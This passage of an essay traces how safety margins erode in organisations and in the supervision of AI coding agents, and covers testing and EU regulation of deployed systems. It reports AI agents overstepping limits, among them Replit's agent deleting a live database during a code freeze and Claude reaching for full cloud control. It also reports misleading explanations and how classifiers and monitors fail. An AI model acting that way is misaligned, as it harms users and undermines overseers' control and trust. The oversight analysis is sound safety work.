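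The boundary is hard to see because dangerous systems usually have several defences, and removing one has no immediate effect. Suppose one seriously wrong refund starts each day in the shop, and three independent checks (a rule in the software, a fraud score and a member of staff) each stop 90% of them. On average, one gets through every 1,000 days. If staff stop checking, one gets through every 100 days, but the shop still has a 55% chance of seeing no loss in the first 60 days. Staff could reasonably conclude that their check was unnecessary. If the fraud score later fails too, one gets through every ten days.

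Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each made sensible savings at different times, and none of them could see how the savings combined. In such a situation, one person's normal behaviour can set off an accident. Preventing that act would probably only delay the accident until something else set it off.

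| Theory | What builds up | Why it continues | Course before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Events that contradict accepted beliefs | People miss or misread them | One long stage in a fixed order |
| Vaughan | Deviations that people have examined and accepted | Earlier deviations ended well | A series of small steps |
| Rasmussen | Savings in effort and money that use up the safety margin | Each saving helps the person who makes it | A gradual movement with random variation |

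The sudden accident at the end doesn't show that the risk rose suddenly. In the refund example, the daily chance of a loss rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a loss would be equally sudden at either rate.

### The problem of hindsight

These histories all start from a known disaster and work backwards. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, sets out an objection to this method, drawing on the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. Every complex system has stuck valves, hidden warning lights and small breaches of procedure. In some accidents, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several trivial faults happen to combine. Afterwards they look like warnings, but beforehand nothing distinguished them from countless other faults that caused no accident.

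Perrow also complained, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that investigations examine only systems that failed. Suppose inquiries into ten accidents find that staff had relaxed their checks before nine of them. That would be little evidence that relaxing checks causes accidents if staff had also relaxed their checks at nine out of ten companies that never had an accident.

A slow build-up can also end in disaster without anyone growing careless. In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight after tiny fatigue cracks between the rivets abruptly joined into one long crack. Engineers had believed, based on extensive experiments and decades of experience, that no crack could grow from undetectable to dangerous between two inspections. Downer argues that this belief was wrong but reasonable. Official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance,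 but Downer points out that any airline's maintenance looks messy if examined closely enough.

Vaughan has the best reply for an individual case. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, many written before Challenger exploded, to reconstruct what engineers and managers thought at the time. This guards against distorted memories, but not against Perrow's complaint, since she chose the case because of the explosion.

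NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from pieces of foam that broke off during launch. Vaughan describes both losses as a gradual slide in which people misread early warnings. The repetition makes coincidence less likely, but it is not independent confirmation, because Vaughan advised the board that investigated Columbia and wrote a chapter of its report, as she relates in *NASA Revisited*.

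*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer model based on Rasmussen's ideas reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his account is coherent, but a model built from his assumptions can't establish that real organisations behave that way.

More convincing evidence would come from measuring how supervision changes in a large group of people who were not selected because something had gone wrong. Records of how people use AI agents now make this possible.

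### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, which at the time of the study asked for permission before each action by default. Users could choose to have all actions approved automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

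More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people continue to supervise, but move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether people catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer see permission requests also have to interrupt actions that a newcomer could refuse. And if experienced users' turns were twice as long, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would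 mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute.

Less intervention can also be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Someone who checks a better agent less often may face no more risk than before. The danger Vaughan and Rasmussen describe comes from people relaxing faster than the system improves, and neither approval rates nor interruption counts measure that gap.

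### Whether individual users change gradually

Anthropic calls the rise in automatic approval gradual and interprets it as "a steady accumulation of trust". The published curve is an average over users, so individual users could have changed in different ways. Each might extend automatic approval to a few more sessions every month, or each might switch it on permanently on a single day. If those days were spread out, the average would still be smooth, as with the ten refund agents.

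The average rate of automatic approval could rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. This effect may explain part of the result. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

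Anthropic's curve makes jumps harder to see because it is smoothed and plots the number of sessions on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. Going from 50 sessions to 750 takes about four doublings. If each doubling added five percentage points to the approval rate, the rate would rise as much between sessions 50 and 100 as between sessions 375 and 750. Most of the change would then happen in the early sessions, roughly as Tyre and Orlikowski's brief window of adaptation would predict. Anthropic could settle whether the change is gradual or abrupt by plotting each user's own approval rate over successive blocks of, say, 20 sessions.

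Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission, a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything on a computer. Each person's first rule widens the agent's permissions in a single edit, so the seemingly gradual growth across users consists of abrupt individual changes.

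### The longest uninterrupted runs

Anthropic also measured how long the agent works in each turn before it stops. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This rise continued smoothly across new model releases. Anthropic argues that if the models' abilities alone determined how long people let them work, each release would have produced a sharp jump. So users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably played a part. But the rise could be smooth even if new models caused it, because some people may take weeks longer than others to discover what a new model can do.

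The trend partly reversed after mid-January, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users also doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suspects that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. A company could see the same reversal in its figures after hiring new staff, even if its longest-serving employees were still checking the system less every month.

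Supervision can also change on a set date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, replaces most requests for permission. Users who had set a different default kept it, but for many others the main supervisor changed from a person to a program without any gradual growth of trust. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

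### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully because it is usually right. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that they pay more attention when they are asked about something larger and less often.

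An experiment gives much stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which request should be refused. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

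Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The drop may reflect fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and can't show whether a person's attention fades slowly or switches off at some point. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Staff given more breaks would probably still miss most of the dangerous requests.

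The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), and its performance did not decline over a session. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%, so a person who approves routine requests adds very little protection beyond the classifier. However, the testers were not protecting their own work, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could destroy something they need.

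Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out sessions the system didn't flag. If the system raised more false alarms for auto mode sessions, their percentage would be lower even if they caused as much harm.

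Replacing people with a classifier also changes how supervision can fail. Tired users miss different things at different times, but a faulty update to the classifier could affect all of them on the same day. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The user, who may not have seen a request for hours, then has to judge the cases the classifier flagged as most doubtful.

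### Permissions and failures

Challenger remains the clearest documented case in which people widened the limits step by step before a failure. Comparable histories of AI agents are hard to find because reports usually begin with the damage. In 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. INFORMS's *Five Events That Made AI Agents Real* (2026) adds that the agent invented thousands of fake users and gave misleading explanations. Afterward, people in the industry began to demand that agents get only the access they need and ask for approval before destroying anything.

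The case shows what an agent with broad access can do, but the INFORMS article doesn't describe how the agent got that access. Someone may have extended its permissions gradually after weeks of good work, as Vaughan's theory would suggest. Or the agent may have been able to delete the database from its first day, in which case the accident happened suddenly without any change in the risk.

Permissions can also widen within a single task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. A classifier blocked the attempt. If a person had approved it by habit, the account's exposure would have increased abruptly. An investigator would need a dated record of every permission the agent had held to distinguish such an abrupt change from a gradual one or from access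 that was too broad all along.

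## When to test and review a deployed system

A dated record of model versions, prompts and permissions helps investigators after an accident and lets an organisation review its system whenever one of these changes. The organisation can instead review on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, but each approach misses changes that the other would catch.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose an organisation tests its system every T days. A sudden drop can happen at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and T days at worst. A slide takes longer to find because it starts out too small to detect. If the score falls by s points a day and the test can detect a fall of d points, the slide becomes detectable after d/s days. The next test comes T/2 days later on average, so the total delay is about:

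d/s + T/2

If the shop tests its refund agent every 90 days and can detect a fall of 3 points, it finds a sudden drop after 45 days on average. A gradual decline of half a point a month takes 180 days to become detectable, so the shop finds it after 225 days on average.

A gradual decline can cause more mistakes than a sudden drop. If a shop's system handles 1,000 conversations a day, a sudden drop of 4 percentage points causes 40 extra mistakes a day, or 1,800 in 45 days. The gradual decline causes about 4,300 extra mistakes before the shop notices it.

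| How the shop tests | Delay, sudden drop of 4 points | Delay, slide of half a point a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, detecting 3 points | 45 days | 225 days |
| Every month, detecting 3 points | 15 days | 195 days |
| Every quarter, detecting 1.5 points | 45 days | 135 days |
| Every quarter, but only against the previous quarter | 45 days | Never found |
| Only after a change in the shop's log | None if the log contains the cause, otherwise never found | Never found |

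Monthly testing takes three times as many tests as quarterly testing but finds the slide only 13% sooner. Halving the detection limit finds the slide 40% sooner, but it takes about four times as many answers per test because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. So frequent tests are better for catching sudden drops, and precise tests are better for catching slides. Frequent tests also help with slides if the shop adds up small shortfalls across tests, as the cumulative-sum detector does.

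Tests triggered by events can catch a sudden change on the day it happens, or earlier if the shop tests a new version before using it. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, Murphy (2026) reports that technology executives recommend such retests. But a slow decline like EuroSCORE's involves no edit to trigger a test, and providers don't announce every change. If the shop's log records 80% of sudden changes and quarterly tests find the rest, the shop detects a sudden change after 9 days on average, instead of 45 with quarterly tests alone.

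Tests run on a fixed schedule can also miss a temporary fault. If tests are T days apart, a fault that lasts L days has an L/T chance of overlapping with one. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, so a quarterly test would have had a 6% chance of running while it was live. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 lasted 47 days in all, so a quarterly test would have had about an even chance of running during them.

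### Fixed versions and tests before an upgrade

A customer can choose when to change models by pinning, which means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning doesn't prevent serving faults or keep an old model's knowledge current, and it works only until the provider retires the snapshot. In November 2026, AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reported that GitHub was retiring three models, including Claude Opus 5, from the business plans of its coding assistant. Default set-ups switch to the replacements automatically, but custom workflows that name a retired model fail. A team that used a retired model to grade other software would also lose its baseline, because the replacement may grade more or less strictly.

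Upgrading the model in a deployed system often takes a lot of work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents whose companies had replaced the model in a working application during the past year, 70% said the switch took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and 45% said their company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

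Before an upgrade, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same requests, several times each. It should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance it will accept. It should also test the model together with its harness. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that differences between harnesses now affect results more than differences between the leading models.

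Passing such a test is limited evidence of safety. If a new version makes no dangerous mistakes in 200 requests, it could still make them about 1.5% of the time, or 15 times a day in a shop with 1,000 daily conversations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the field has no accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour tests should cover. Many failures are visible only in the agent's intermediate steps, which ordinary tests of the final answer don't check. The paper also cites evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

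In an August 2026 survey, however, 56% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents said they already let certain changes go live on automated test results alone, or plan to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the July figure as 75%. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect a different group of respondents.

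### Gradual rollout, probes, resets and rollback

A company can limit the harm from a bad upgrade by giving the new version to a few users first. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes how providers randomly route some users to an updated model and compare it with the current one. Both versions run at the same time, so a holiday or a sale affects them equally.

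Suppose the shop sends 5% of its 1,000 daily conversations to a new version that doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 2% to 4%. The shop would need about 500 conversations, or ten days, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would cause about ten extra wrong refunds, compared with 200 if every customer got the new version for those ten days. But ten days is too short to reveal problems that build up in the agent's notes or in staff habits. A trial also helps only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, so their approval didn't reveal the problem.

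Lightweight automatic probes can alert operators to unannounced changes in a deployed system. For example, a jump in hourly log-probability readings can trigger a full test, which shows whether the change matters to customers. Panellists quoted in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) also recommend continuously evaluating models in use.

Periodic resets limit drift that comes from an agent's context or notes. If the notes lower the agent's score by half a point a month, restoring an approved copy every month keeps the loss below half a point. But resets also erase useful notes, and they don't address changes in customers or laws. Reminding the agent of its goal is less drastic, but it reduced drift only modestly in short experiments.

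Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only while that version is still available. The shop also has to keep the matching prompts and tools, since instructions rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one. It should save dated copies of the agent's notes too, because notes written after the update can preserve some of the unwanted behaviour.

### Assessing a change from existing logs

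A rollout exposes customers to a change before the company knows its effects. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*AGENT-RISK*, October 2026) propose a way to learn as much as possible beforehand from logs of the current agent. In their main example, a second model gives each of the agent's actions a risk score. A gate uses the score to allow the action, end the task, or refuse the action and let the agent try something else. The company wants to know how much harm would occur under a stricter gate.

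For each logged run, the method finds the first step at which the new gate would have acted differently. If there is no such step, the log already shows the outcome. If the new gate would have ended the run, the log shows any harm up to that point, and the company decides in advance how to count the unfinished task. If the gate would have refused an action and let the agent continue, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. The total chance of harm is therefore:

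P(harm) = P(harm and no difference) + P(harm and run ended) + P(harm and agent continues)

The company can read the first two terms from the log. For the third, it needs comparable logged cases, new runs started from a saved copy of the situation, or a range from the best case to the worst.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 logged conversations and wants to add a rule that refuses some refunds and lets the agent propose something else. The rule would change nothing in 900 conversations, of which 20 ended in a wrong refund. In the other 100, the rule would have refused a refund and the agent would have continued. The error rate under the new rule would be 2% if all 100 end well and 12% if they all end badly. The shop has to rerun only those 100 conversations to narrow the range.

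The company first states the proposed change and the level of harm it will accept. It then replays the log, reads off the results of the settled runs, and either reruns the others or sets bounds on their results. Finally, it approves the change, rejects it, or specifies what evidence is missing.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried this on 7,200 logged runs of an agent that carried out computer commands in an isolated test environment. They assessed two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal, and approved a gate only if they were confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%.

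| | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would have refused an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, but the reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests. Given the existing log, the reruns took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live. A smaller live test, sized afterwards to reach the same decisions reliably, would still have taken about twice as many calls as the reruns.

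The method's results depend on what the company records. For a gate that ends runs, the researchers could rule out levels of harm above 6.4% when the log showed the step at which harm occurred. Without that detail, they could rule out only levels above 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the gate would have ended the run.

Old logs are much less useful for a new model. The original model reproduced all 99 logged runs and the replacement reproduced none, so a company that switches models has to run fresh tests. The method also assumes that the rest of the system stays fixed, so it suits a deliberate, abrupt change and won't detect a gradual decline already under way. Another assumption is that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the log. They tested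 only two models from one family, in simple simulated settings.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must first put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

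A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to CERRE, this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after their release, as long as the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance. The Act's text on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires the new assessment even if the current user keeps using the modified system.

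This rule fits punctuated equilibrium, since expected adjustments need no review and a large unexpected change triggers one. However, it is unclear how the rule applies to some common updates. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a job-screening system replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it, so a provider that describes many possible updates in that assessment may need fewer reassessments.

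A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has touched. For example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The first vendor updates its model under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though neither system has had a substantial modification. The hospital would have to test the two together to find out.

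The Act also requires monitoring after release, which is better suited to gradual change. The amending law, available on EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database), sets most of the dates below. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
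| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The reassessment rule therefore has little practical effect in December 2026. Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. If a private company's older system becomes less accurate over the years because its users or their circumstances change, it could still never come under the high-risk rules.

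### Other rules for updates

The EU has a separate code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

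The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats model evaluations as part of a model's whole lifecycle and provides for updates to companies' safety reports on their models. This can cover both gradual and sudden change. But the chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, not to the systems that customers build with them, so updating a model report does not replace testing the shop's agent.

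The incident-reporting deadlines in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice suit sudden harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, so no deadline applies while harm builds up unnoticed.

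In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get future updates approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the agency has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application, though some other modifications still need one. The plans are designed for deliberate changes that the manufacturer can foresee. They could allow regular retraining to counter slow drift, but someone still has to notice that the device has become less accurate.

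Leading AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which can include commitments to re-evaluate a model when certain conditions trigger it. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared these commitments with the third draft of the code, measure by measure. Their July 2025 comparison covers what companies had published, which may differ from what they do. Companies can also revise voluntary commitments, so a customer who relies on a particular trigger should check the current version. A trigger based on a model's capabilities would not necessarily catch a serving fault, which can make answers worse without making the model more capable.

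### Objections about cost and small changes

Burdensome reviews can discourage improvements. If every repair required a new assessment, a provider might leave a known fault in place, so CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule on substantial modification. Its paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is reasonable. Customers have a similar problem with upgrades. If a new model came out every three months and each upgrade took six weeks, a team would spend nearly half the year on upgrades. It could skip some versions, but the eventual switch might then be a bigger change.

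Ignoring small updates is also risky because small losses can add up. Suppose the shop accepts any new version that scores less than 3 points below its predecessor. Twelve monthly updates that each lose half a point would all pass, and the agent would be 6 points worse after a year. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the burden on companies.

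The shop can apply the same idea with less work by also comparing each new version's scores with those of the first version it approved, and setting a limit on the total drop.

Since a small edit can have a large effect, as with Grok's prompt, the shop could run a short automatic test after every edit and save the expensive full review for versions that fail. A higher refund limit should get the full review even if the agent passes the test, because it raises the possible loss.
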